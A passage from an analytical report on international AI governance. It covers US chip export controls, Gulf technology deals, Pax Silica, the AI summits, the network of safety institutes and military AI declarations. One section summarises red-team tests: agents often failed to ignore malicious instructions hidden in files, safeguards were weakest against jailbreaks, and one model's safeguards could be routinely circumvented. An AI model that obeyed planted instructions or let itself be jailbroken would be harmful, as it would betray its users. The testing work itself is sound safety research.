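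Reuters, citing Axios, reported that Trump had authorised action against companies suspected of diversion three times that year and that Lutnick had repeatedly obstructed it. On 13 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on television that his department, State, Defense and the trade representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list. He added that "Commerce has the pen", according to the Associated Press's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). A person familiar with the Commerce investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened in it.

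Three days later BIS published its new rule and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the agency's attempt to distance itself from its own rule unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* reports that Lutnick agreed to testify before a Senate committee in December.

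Neither explanation predicts a quarrel like this, because both treat the United States as a single actor. One could defend them by citing Trump's suggestion that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If he did, the dispute was partly about how to weigh containment against dependence on Chinese minerals, which reasonable officials could disagree about.

But this does not explain the rule's timing. BIS had warned about rented computing power in May 2025, and the House had passed a bill on it in January 2026. The rule came out only after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, following reports of a relationship with Megaspeed's former head, whom American intelligence reportedly suspected of spying for China. China has denied the allegation. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, said the scandal had driven the rule. He may be overstating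 its role, since a 132-page regulation takes longer than a week to write. The draft probably existed already, and the scandal made it harder for Commerce to hold it back.

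## Bilateral AI deals with Gulf states and allies, and Pax Silica

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled a plan for a giant AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The rule would have given the UAE the same quota as most of the world, but now the UAE had its own terms. The United States later made technology deals with Saudi Arabia, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, and brought many of its partners into a supply chain group called Pax Silica.

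The hegemonic explanation predicts that a dominant state will use bilateral deals when it wants to restrain its partners. Some of these deals restrain the partner, but others impose almost no obligations on it.

### The Emirati and Saudi deals

The UAE wanted chips mainly for G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi. The Biden administration had limited G42's chip purchases because of the company's ties to China. G42 began removing Chinese hardware, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under an agreement that the US and UAE governments helped draft. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the agreement set binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection.

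The two governments summarised their May 2025 framework differently. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) describes a one-gigawatt data centre, which would use roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, as the first part of a five-gigawatt campus that would meet American security standards. It also says the framework will make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that the White House stressed the UAE's obligations to pay for American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones. Sources told Reuters that the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Diffusion Rule's quota, outside the special authorisations, had been about 50,000 H100s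 over three years.

The chips took a year to arrive. In July 2025 the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, told The National (2025) that teams were working "to get chips moving". The Wall Street Journal reported in October that Lutnick was holding back approvals until the UAE made its promised investments. In November Commerce authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, 7 per cent of the annual figure in the Reuters report. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025) credited the decision to "sustained engagement" between the two governments. The working group that the governments had promised to set up within 30 days held its first interagency meeting in March 2026. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reports that American officials at the meeting tied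 continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance". In May the ambassador confirmed that a first batch had been delivered.

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a category for close partners. But according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), AI chips still need a licence unless every end user is the Emirati government or a company on an approved list of eight American firms and two Emirati ones, G42 and Core42. The two Emirati firms' approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it, and they must apply again if they have not become American companies by then. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* notes that the UAE belongs to none of the four main international export control regimes. BIS trusts most A:5 countries as a whole but vets Emirati recipients individually.

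The published summaries of the framework are vague, but the July rule is binding American law. BIS can remove a company from the list without consulting the UAE, whereas the UAE can respond only by withholding something the United States wants, such as investment. G42 is also going beyond the rule's requirements by piloting a system that tracks every workload on its American chips and lets American officials check who is using them. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called this voluntary, but G42 has good reason to volunteer because its approval is about to expire.

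Saudi Arabia launched its own AI company, Humain, during the same Trump trip. The two governments signed an AI partnership in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington and raised his country's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The Commerce Department then gave Humain the same allowance as G42, subject to security and reporting conditions. The July 2026 rule gave Saudi Arabia nothing comparable to the UAE's new status.

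### The Technology Prosperity Deals

Britain signed the first Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* covers AI, nuclear energy, quantum computing and telecommunications. On AI, the two governments intend to fund joint research, share computing power with researchers, and promote exports of American and British chips, data centres and models. The memorandum sets no conditions on who may use American chips in Britain. On research security, the governments acknowledge each other's "mature approaches" and plan to share effective practices and analyse threats together. The memorandum creates no legal obligations, commits no money, and lets either side leave on 180 days' notice. Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) points out that most of the publicity was about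 American companies' investments in Britain, which the memorandum did not require.

The Japanese and South Korean deals followed in late October, during Trump's visit to Asia. They cover many of the same fields and are also non-binding. The series continued with the White House's *Technology Prosperity Deal Between the United States and Sweden* (2026), whose preamble repeats some of the British wording almost exactly.

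The British deal soon stalled. It takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, according to one of its clauses. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington had suspended the deal because it was frustrated with the trade talks, in which it wanted changes to British food standards and the tax on digital services. Washington was using a technology agreement as leverage on trade, not responding to chips being diverted to China. Britain could resist because the memorandum had promised so little.

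### The American AI Exports Program

Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Groups of companies propose a complete package of chips, data centres, networks, models, security and applications for a foreign market. The Commerce Department consults other departments in choosing among the proposals, and the government supports the selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The packages remain subject to export controls. Commerce opened the programme in October 2025 by asking companies for comments on how it should work.

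The programme is unilateral, since Washington decides which companies and markets to support, but it depends on governments being willing to buy. The bilateral deals help Washington find those buyers, and the British text uses the programme's language about offering the "full stack".

The order's stated aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from American adversaries. Containing China by denying it customers calls for a different form of agreement than containing it by denying it chips. An agreement to withhold chips needs only the countries that can supply them, and every extra member is another possible leak, while an agreement to deny China customers should include as many countries as possible.

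### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, tries to do both. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands and the UAE attended the first summit but did not sign, according to Asia Times. The UAE signed a month later. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate, broader AI Opportunity Statement.

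All the Pax Silica signatories seem to have signed the same text. The version on the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* page matches the one Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The signatories "encourage" partnerships across the supply chain and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to technology. The declaration is not a treaty and does not require members to refuse any sale or supplier.

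NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a harsher version as the complete declaration in December 2025.

| Subject | Version printed by NE Global | Version published by Japan and Lithuania |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Reduce "coercive" dependencies | Reduce "excessive" dependencies |
| Overcapacity | "State-backed" overcapacity | Overcapacity |
| Protecting technology | Coordinate enforcement against "countries or entities of concern" | Cooperate on enforcement, with no target named |
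| Networks | Use "only" trusted networks, free of such countries' control | Use trusted networks |
| Trump | Recalls his call for new economic alliances | Does not mention him |

Every difference makes the Japanese and Lithuanian version easier for a government that trades heavily with China to sign. The harsher text may have been an American draft that partners softened, or a separate statement for an American audience. If partners softened it, the United States gave up the clause closest to its containment aim to get signatures.

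Washington also chose whom to admit. It left India out at first, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports worries in India that the country had missed a chance to shape chip supply chains. The American ambassador announced in January 2026 that India would be invited, and India signed on 20 February. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) interprets this as a sign that relations between the two countries were recovering after a turbulent year. India's relations with Washington had changed in two months, with hardly any change in its place in the chip supply chain.

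On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) gives the text, which calls the protection of sensitive technologies a shared task and proposes five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security. The ten were the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the UAE. The Netherlands, Germany and the European Union, which had all joined in June, did not sign. A smaller group may be forming within the larger one, although proposing working groups commits the signatories to little.

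### Whether terms follow compliance costs

In Verdier's model of the nuclear regime, founders offer general terms to states that can comply easily and side deals to those that find compliance harder. Pax Silica's common text and the separate technology deals look like that combination. If the model applies, the UAE should face heavier conditions than Britain or Japan and get more in return, because it had Chinese suppliers to give up and did not belong to the export control regimes.

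| Partner | Compliance cost | Security conditions | Investment promised in the United States | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | High: Chinese ties, outside the control regimes | Approved recipients, checks on use | $1.4 trillion, including matching data centres | Large-scale access to chips |
| Saudi Arabia | High, for similar reasons | Security and reporting rules for Humain | Almost $1 trillion | Access to chips |
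| Britain | Low: already shares most controls | General cooperation on research security | None in the technology deal | Joint research |
| Japan and South Korea | Low for chips | General cooperation on research security | $550 billion and $350 billion, in separate trade deals | Joint research, and lower tariffs under the trade deals |

The security conditions do follow compliance costs. Washington demanded the most supervision from the partners whose companies were most likely to pass chips to China, and little from countries that already had similar rules. Access to chips also fits this pattern to some extent, though the UAE's benefit looks larger than it is because Britain and Japan could already buy the same chips without a special deal.

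The payments do not fit Verdier's account, in which founders pay reluctant states to join, because the UAE promised to pay the founder. Compliance costs can't explain the size of the promises either, because Japan already had its own controls on chipmaking equipment and still promised an enormous sum in return for lower tariffs. In both cases, Washington seems to have charged according to what the partner wanted and could afford. The figures are also pledges, some for investments that would have happened anyway, so they are a poor guide to what each partner actually paid.

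The United States is probably more like a seller than a treaty founder. It controls a scarce product, sets different terms for each customer, and asks some of them to stop buying from a competitor. Like Verdier's founders, it needs to know how much each partner is willing to give up, and a year of delays may have helped it find out.

### Joining because the alternative got worse

A partner may sign an agreement without gaining from it. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber uses the term "go-it-alone power" for some states' ability to change other states' options by moving ahead without them. Once they have moved, the others can no longer keep the old situation, and they join because staying outside would be worse, even if they would have preferred that nobody had moved. Gruber's examples include Mexico, which sought a trade agreement with the United States after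 Canada had obtained one that could draw investment away from Mexico.

Suppose American chips are worth 15 to a Gulf state and its Chinese suppliers are worth 3. If it can buy from both, it gets 18. Washington then introduces a licence requirement that cuts off the American chips, which leaves the state with 3. Washington offers to restore them if the state gives up its Chinese suppliers and accepts inspections and investments that reduce its payoff by 5. The deal is worth 15 − 5 = 10. The state signs because 10 is more than 3, although it had 18 before Washington acted.

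The UAE could buy advanced chips without a licence until October 2023, when Washington extended its controls to the Gulf. The May 2025 framework was a partial and expensive restoration of that access, but a large gain over the Diffusion Rule. Whether Gruber's argument describes the UAE therefore depends on whether the baseline is the period before October 2023 or the Diffusion Rule. The earlier baseline seems fairer for explaining how Washington got its bargaining power, because the licence requirement took effect and the Diffusion Rule's quotas never did. But demand for chips grew enormously after 2023, so a return to licence-free access would have been worth more in 2025 than before.

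A second difficulty is that Gruber's states need not intend to harm those they leave behind, whereas Washington imposed the licence requirement deliberately and could lift it for anyone it liked. That is closer to ordinary coercion. India fits Gruber better. Pax Silica took nothing from India, but critics there feared the consequences of being absent while others made the rules.

*The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) describes a similar trap for countries that align closely with one AI power. They gain computing capacity now, but their future access depends on keeping up with that power's foreign policy. The approval that G42 must renew in April 2027 is an example. Some European critics went further, with infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, a Spanish opinion piece, calling the EU's signature a form of vassalage. That description is hard to reconcile with a text that lets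 every signatory carry on trading as before.

### How partners bargained

Gulf governments also have alternatives. In December 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because of American demands about its use of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. In the example above, staying outside was worth 3 to the Gulf state, and Washington could have asked for up to 7 more before the Gulf state refused. If better Chinese chips raised the value of staying outside to 8, Washington could ask for only 2 more. A partner can therefore gain from keeping its ties with China even if it never intends to choose China.

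The UAE ambassador now says, "We are not hedging." Saying so publicly weakens the UAE's threat to go elsewhere, but it also reassures Congress and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose approval the UAE needs. The UAE may have judged that trust was worth more than the threat. It did get some of what it wanted: large volumes of chips, approval for a company that Washington had distrusted two years earlier, and, in July 2026, a status that no other country outside the control regimes had needed a special list to receive. BIS's reasons for granting that status included military help against Iran, which had nothing to do with AI. At the same time, according to BIS, the UAE reaffirmed that it would match its own data centres with American ones. Bargaining continued after the signing, as Washington delayed the chips and the UAE offered more monitoring.

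The Netherlands bargained from a stronger position because of ASML. It stayed outside Pax Silica for six months. When its trade minister went to Washington to join in June 2026, he also lobbied against the Match Act, a bill that would let the United States restrict what ASML sells and services in China. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) concludes that joining gave the two governments a place to negotiate but did not settle the dispute. The Dutch remained free to object, but in November the Senate was still considering a proposal to make allies match American controls.

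Europe as a whole may have got less than it could have. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a coherent chip policy weakens its bargaining power, and that American strategy treats a divided Europe as easier to manage. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as an opportunity for European business. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed separately in the same week, so Washington gained the EU's signature while keeping its direct ties to member states.

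### A club with bilateral deals inside it

Pax Silica is best described as a club. It has a common text, but by Ruggie's standard it is only weakly multilateral because the text contains hardly any rules for members' conduct. Its founder controls admission. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that Taiwan takes part without signing, through a joint statement between the American and Taiwanese representative offices. Japan also signed a separate statement with Washington just before the first summit.

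The terms that matter most are bilateral or unilateral. Singapore had belonged to Pax Silica from the start and signed the San Francisco declaration. A day later, BIS's new rule named it as a diversion risk, while the UAE, which had joined later, had a presumption of approval and a list of authorised recipients. Both countries are small, rich trading centres, and neither can threaten the United States. Their different treatment supports the hegemonic explanation, provided that American needs include money, energy and military help as well as containment. The structural explanation can explain why Washington deals easily with weaker states, but not why the UAE got better terms than Singapore.

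This resembles hub and spokes, but Washington's Asian allies in the 1950s could not agree on a regional alliance, whereas Pax Silica's members have all signed one text that leaves out the difficult matters. Washington seems content with that. According to XYZ's Polish report *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, Helberg told the Financial Times that the G7 and G20 were poorly suited to building AI networks. He also wanted an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, whose emphasis on digital sovereignty he thought might encourage countries to duplicate each other's work. This is good evidence that Washington chose Pax Silica over existing multilateral forums. It does not show that Washington imposed bilateral deals, since the UAE also had strong reason to prefer its own deal to a place in the middle tier.

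All of these arrangements include the United States, so they cannot show what forms AI agreements would take without it. They also provide little evidence yet about how long such arrangements last. The effort to draw G42 away from China began under Biden and continued under Trump, but Pax Silica and the Technology Prosperity Deals have existed under only one administration.

Private interests also make the Gulf deals harder to interpret. In May 2025, the month of the framework, a cryptocurrency company part-owned by Trump's family announced that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, would use its digital currency for a $2 billion investment. The July 2026 rule provided for favourable review of MGX's applications for chips. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. These links do not prove that the payment bought favourable treatment, because American officials already had strategic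 reasons to want Emirati money and loyalty. But they make the UAE's unusually good terms weaker evidence about American strategic needs.

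## The AI summits and the network of safety institutes

The AI summits are a better test than the chip deals or Pax Silica of how agreements form when the United States is not in charge. Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted one. The summits and the network of government testing institutes that grew out of them have both continued from Biden's presidency into Trump's second term.

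### What governments signed

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He invited China over the objections of some in his own party, arguing that a serious strategy had to involve all the leading AI powers. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks together. They also accepted that their policies might differ with national circumstances and laws, so no signatory had to change anything.

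At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and a statement of intent to link their national safety institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement saying they aimed to agree on what level of risk from a model would be unacceptable without safeguards. China signed none of these texts, though DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that Chinese representatives attended. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, separately promised to publish their own risk thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model that exceeded them.

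| Summit | Endorsed by | Main commitment | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Study the risks of frontier AI together | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | Link safety institutes; work towards shared risk thresholds | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Make AI inclusive and sustainable, and widen access to it | No | Yes |
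| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at the close | Voluntary work on access, skills, science and trustworthy AI | Yes | Yes |

The balance of computing power between the United States and China did not swing back and forth in these years, but their signatures did.

### The refusals in Paris

The United States gave no detailed reasons for refusing the Paris statement. The best evidence of its reasons is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit, three weeks after Trump took office. Vance said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. He also attacked European rules on American technology companies and cautioned governments against partnerships with authoritarian states. An administration with these views had little reason to sign the Paris text, which called for closer coordination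 of international AI governance, less concentrated AI markets and AI that was sustainable for the planet.

Britain also refused to sign, but for nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Officials denied they were following Washington, and Britain signed separate agreements in Paris on cybersecurity and sustainability.

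The British explanation is only partly convincing. Three days after the summit the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, so its concern about national security was probably real. But a year later it endorsed a text in New Delhi that was no clearer about global governance. Britain also wanted a trade agreement with the United States at the time, which gave it a good reason not to leave Washington isolated.

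Neither government complained that China would gain more from the statement than it would. Vance's warning about authoritarian partners came closest to this complaint, but it was about buying their technology.

### What Washington endorsed in New Delhi

The New Delhi Declaration has seven themes, including developing people's skills, widening access to AI, using it in science, and making systems trustworthy and energy-efficient (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026). According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the declaration contains no concrete commitments and only highlights voluntary initiatives, such as one to pool research capabilities. It also emphasises respect for national sovereignty (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*). The United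 States therefore endorsed goals without agreeing to share chips, submit models for testing or accept anyone else's rules.

Counts of the signatories differ. Daily Sabah reported 86 countries and two international organisations when the declaration came out on 21 February. Global Government Forum later counted 89 countries and the EU, and Vikaspedia gives 91 countries and organisations. Some governments probably signed later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration.

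Trump was president in both February 2025 and February 2026, so a change of administration cannot explain why the United States refused the 2025 text and endorsed the 2026 one. The difference in wording may explain it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The 2026 declaration was compatible with that position because it respected sovereignty and created no authority.

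Earlier in February 2026, the United States had declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI's dangers that began at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, said American officials had commented on drafts but would not endorse the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to its content or were avoiding international agreements.

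American relations with the hosts may also have mattered. India joined Pax Silica on 20 February, the day before the declaration appeared, so Washington had a reason to give its new partner a successful summit. At the Paris summit a year earlier, Washington had been quarrelling with Europe about regulation. If this is right, Washington used a multilateral declaration to strengthen a bilateral relationship, which fits the hegemonic explanation. The timing alone does not prove this, and the difference in wording between the two declarations may be a sufficient explanation.

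### A club without China

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. These are government teams that test AI models and study how to make them safer. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, announced a network of the institutes in Seoul, and it first met in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election victory. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the American institute, lists ten members in its 2024 fact sheet on the launch: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The American institute was the network's first chair.

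The network's members planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. Their mission statement qualified all four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The network was a club, since its founders chose the members, but it bound them no more tightly than the summit declarations did.

China's absence from the network fits the hegemonic explanation at first sight. TIME reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, told the San Francisco meeting in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road". Schumer did not speak for the Biden administration, but his aim implies excluding China, because China could have influenced testing standards as a member.

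A more innocent explanation is that China had no equivalent institute to send and did not present one until February 2025, but this can't be the whole reason. The network also accepted other government offices with a mandate to work on AI safety, and Beijing could have nominated one. China's membership was still an open question to outsiders in 2024, when IAPS's policy paper *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) discussed its possible inclusion. It is unclear whether Beijing ever asked to join.

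China's exclusion also began earlier, under British chairmanship. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments met leading AI companies to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China. The same eleven signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, and all except Germany and Italy later founded the network with Kenya.

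Britain had thus gathered most of the network's future members a year before the San Francisco meeting, while including China in the wider meeting. It may have preferred this arrangement itself or guessed what Washington would accept.

Exclusion from the network also hurt China less than the chip controls did. The network published its methods and findings, and Singapore put test data online, so Chinese researchers could read most of what the members learned. China mainly lost a say in how the members ran the tests.

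### The joint tests

The network's first exercise showed why governments would need common methods before they could agree on limits. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent and the American one 96.4. After sharing their code and records, the teams traced the gap to differences in how their software read the answers and the maximum answer length it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

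The model scored 82.7 on a reading test when the American team ran it and 73.3 when the British team did, mainly because the Americans had spent more time improving their instructions to the model. An agreement that restricted models above a certain score would therefore be easy to evade unless it also specified how to run the test.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network published in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models in ten languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions.

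The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. An agent passed if, for example, it refused to commit fraud or ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two agents' best pass rates in any language were about 57 and 35 per cent. For a few combinations of model and risk, the rate reached 60 to 70 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent in the earlier conversational tests. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed. AI graders disagreed with human ones in about a quarter of cases, and were usually more lenient.

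The American role shrank from one joint testing exercise to the next. The United States helped lead the first. For the second, Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits it only with input and analysis on the cybersecurity part. For the third, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does not list it among the participants. However, Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten countries, which may be a loose description of the network or may mean that Americans helped without credit.

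More sensitive testing happened outside the joint exercises. In the week of the San Francisco launch, the American and British institutes published findings from their pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Both found that its safeguards could be "routinely circumvented", TIME reported. The tests needed the company's consent and cooperation between two governments, which is easier to arrange than access for ten.

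### A new purpose and a new name

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American companies. That September it published an evaluation in which models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek performed worse and were less secure than American ones.

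The change was large but not complete. In 2024 the Biden administration had already put the institute in charge of a national security taskforce whose aims included maintaining American leadership and keeping adversaries from misusing American technology. In 2026 NIST also removed "Safety Institute" from the name of its research consortium and tasked it with promoting American AI, but restarted its group on chemical and biological security.

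The international network dropped "safety" from its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name probably also made it easier for the American centre to stay.

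All ten founders were still members in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance for independent testers, which covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and find out what a model can really do. The guidance builds on an American document from NIST, so the United States still influences the work. The network's next task, in the second half of 2026, was to agree on further practices, especially for testing agents.

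The network of safety institutes does not license AI models or decide whether companies may release them. When the US government wanted to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export law. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, still considers the network one of the most tangible results of the summits. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) wants the network's members to work with the UN's scientific panel on AI.

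### Rivals, leaders and hosts

Chatham House gives a structural reason for the weak declarations. The United States has no incentive to restrain its leading companies through an international agreement when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models. The two rivals can therefore agree only on texts that require neither restraint nor inspection, and signing such a text gives neither an advantage.

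This also helps explain the erratic signatures. When signing or refusing has almost no consequences, a government's dislike of a phrase or wish to please the host can decide whether it signs. The structural explanation can account for the limits on what the two rivals sign together, but not for which summit texts each one signs.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) add in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that like-minded countries can cooperate more deeply than wider groups, which have less common ground. The summits give this some support, since the ministers at Seoul set a more specific aim without China than Bletchley had with it. The network's institutes also shared code and records, which goes well beyond endorsing principles.

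But the agreements that included only one of the rivals were not binding either. The Paris signatories could have adopted stronger rules without the United States, and the network's ten members did not have to accommodate China. Many governments want access to chips and investment more than they want regulation, as Chatham House also observes. Summits on other subjects usually produce non-binding declarations too. The loose texts are therefore consistent with rivalry between the great powers but are only weak evidence for it.

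The hegemonic explanation fits the network's launch better than its later history. The United States announced the network, hosted its first meeting and chaired it, but did not pay most of the cost. It promised $3.8 million of the research funding announced in San Francisco, through its aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled the next year. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, or $7.2 million. Britain had committed £100 million over two years to its own institute. The United States had most of the leading AI companies, but it was not clearly dominant in government testing.

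This may be why the network survived when American interest declined. In Kindleberger's example, a state that gains 4 from a public good will pay 3 to supply it, but not 10. Shared testing methods are cheap enough for Britain or Singapore to supply without a hegemon. The network's survival is weaker evidence about whether an expensive or binding arrangement could last without American support.

The hosts' ambitions explain the summits' subjects better than either theory does. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and a minister's report to the UK Parliament listed the new British institute and the scientific review among the summit's achievements. Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to attract investment to France. India presented itself as a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), and its summit focused on spreading AI's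 benefits. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found the summit strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments.

Hosts also influence who attends. China came to Bletchley because Sunak invited it, against the advice of people who wanted a meeting of allies. If Washington had organised the first summit, it might have looked more like the San Francisco meeting. But Britain could not get the wider group to do what the smaller one did, and India could not turn 88 endorsements into an obligation for either great power.

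## Declarations on military AI

Governments have discussed military AI mostly in forums separate from the civilian summits. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. On its last day the American delegation released a separate text, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The declaration and the summit's "Call to Action" were both non-binding and covered largely the same subjects. The main difference was that Washington wrote the declaration, while the summit's hosts organised the Call to Action.

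### The American declaration

The declaration largely turned American policy into practices for other armed forces. The Defense Department had adopted ethical principles for military AI in 2020 and updated its directive on autonomous weapons three weeks before the summit. The February draft listed twelve practices, including human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After consulting other governments, the United States published a revised version in November that listed ten practices and did not mention nuclear weapons.

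The U.S. State Department launched the revised text with 45 endorsing states. According to AGORA's summary of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), these states pledged to keep their use of military AI within international law, oversee and test their systems rigorously, reduce bias, train staff and build in safeguards, including the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Each government decides for itself which measures are "appropriate", and no one checks whether it complies.

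By Ruggie's standard the declaration is multilateral, because the same rules of conduct apply to every endorser and any state may join. It is more specific than the civilian summit declarations, since an army can follow the rule "test a weapon before deploying it" in a whole class of cases.

By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) records that 161 participants from 60 countries attended the first plenary meeting that month and planned three working groups, which Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States would chair. Austria is also one of the main advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons, so at least one active endorser did not see the declaration as a substitute for binding rules.

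### The summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The REAIM summits began with more support from the great powers than the American declaration had, and then lost it.

| Summit | Outcome | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
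| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |

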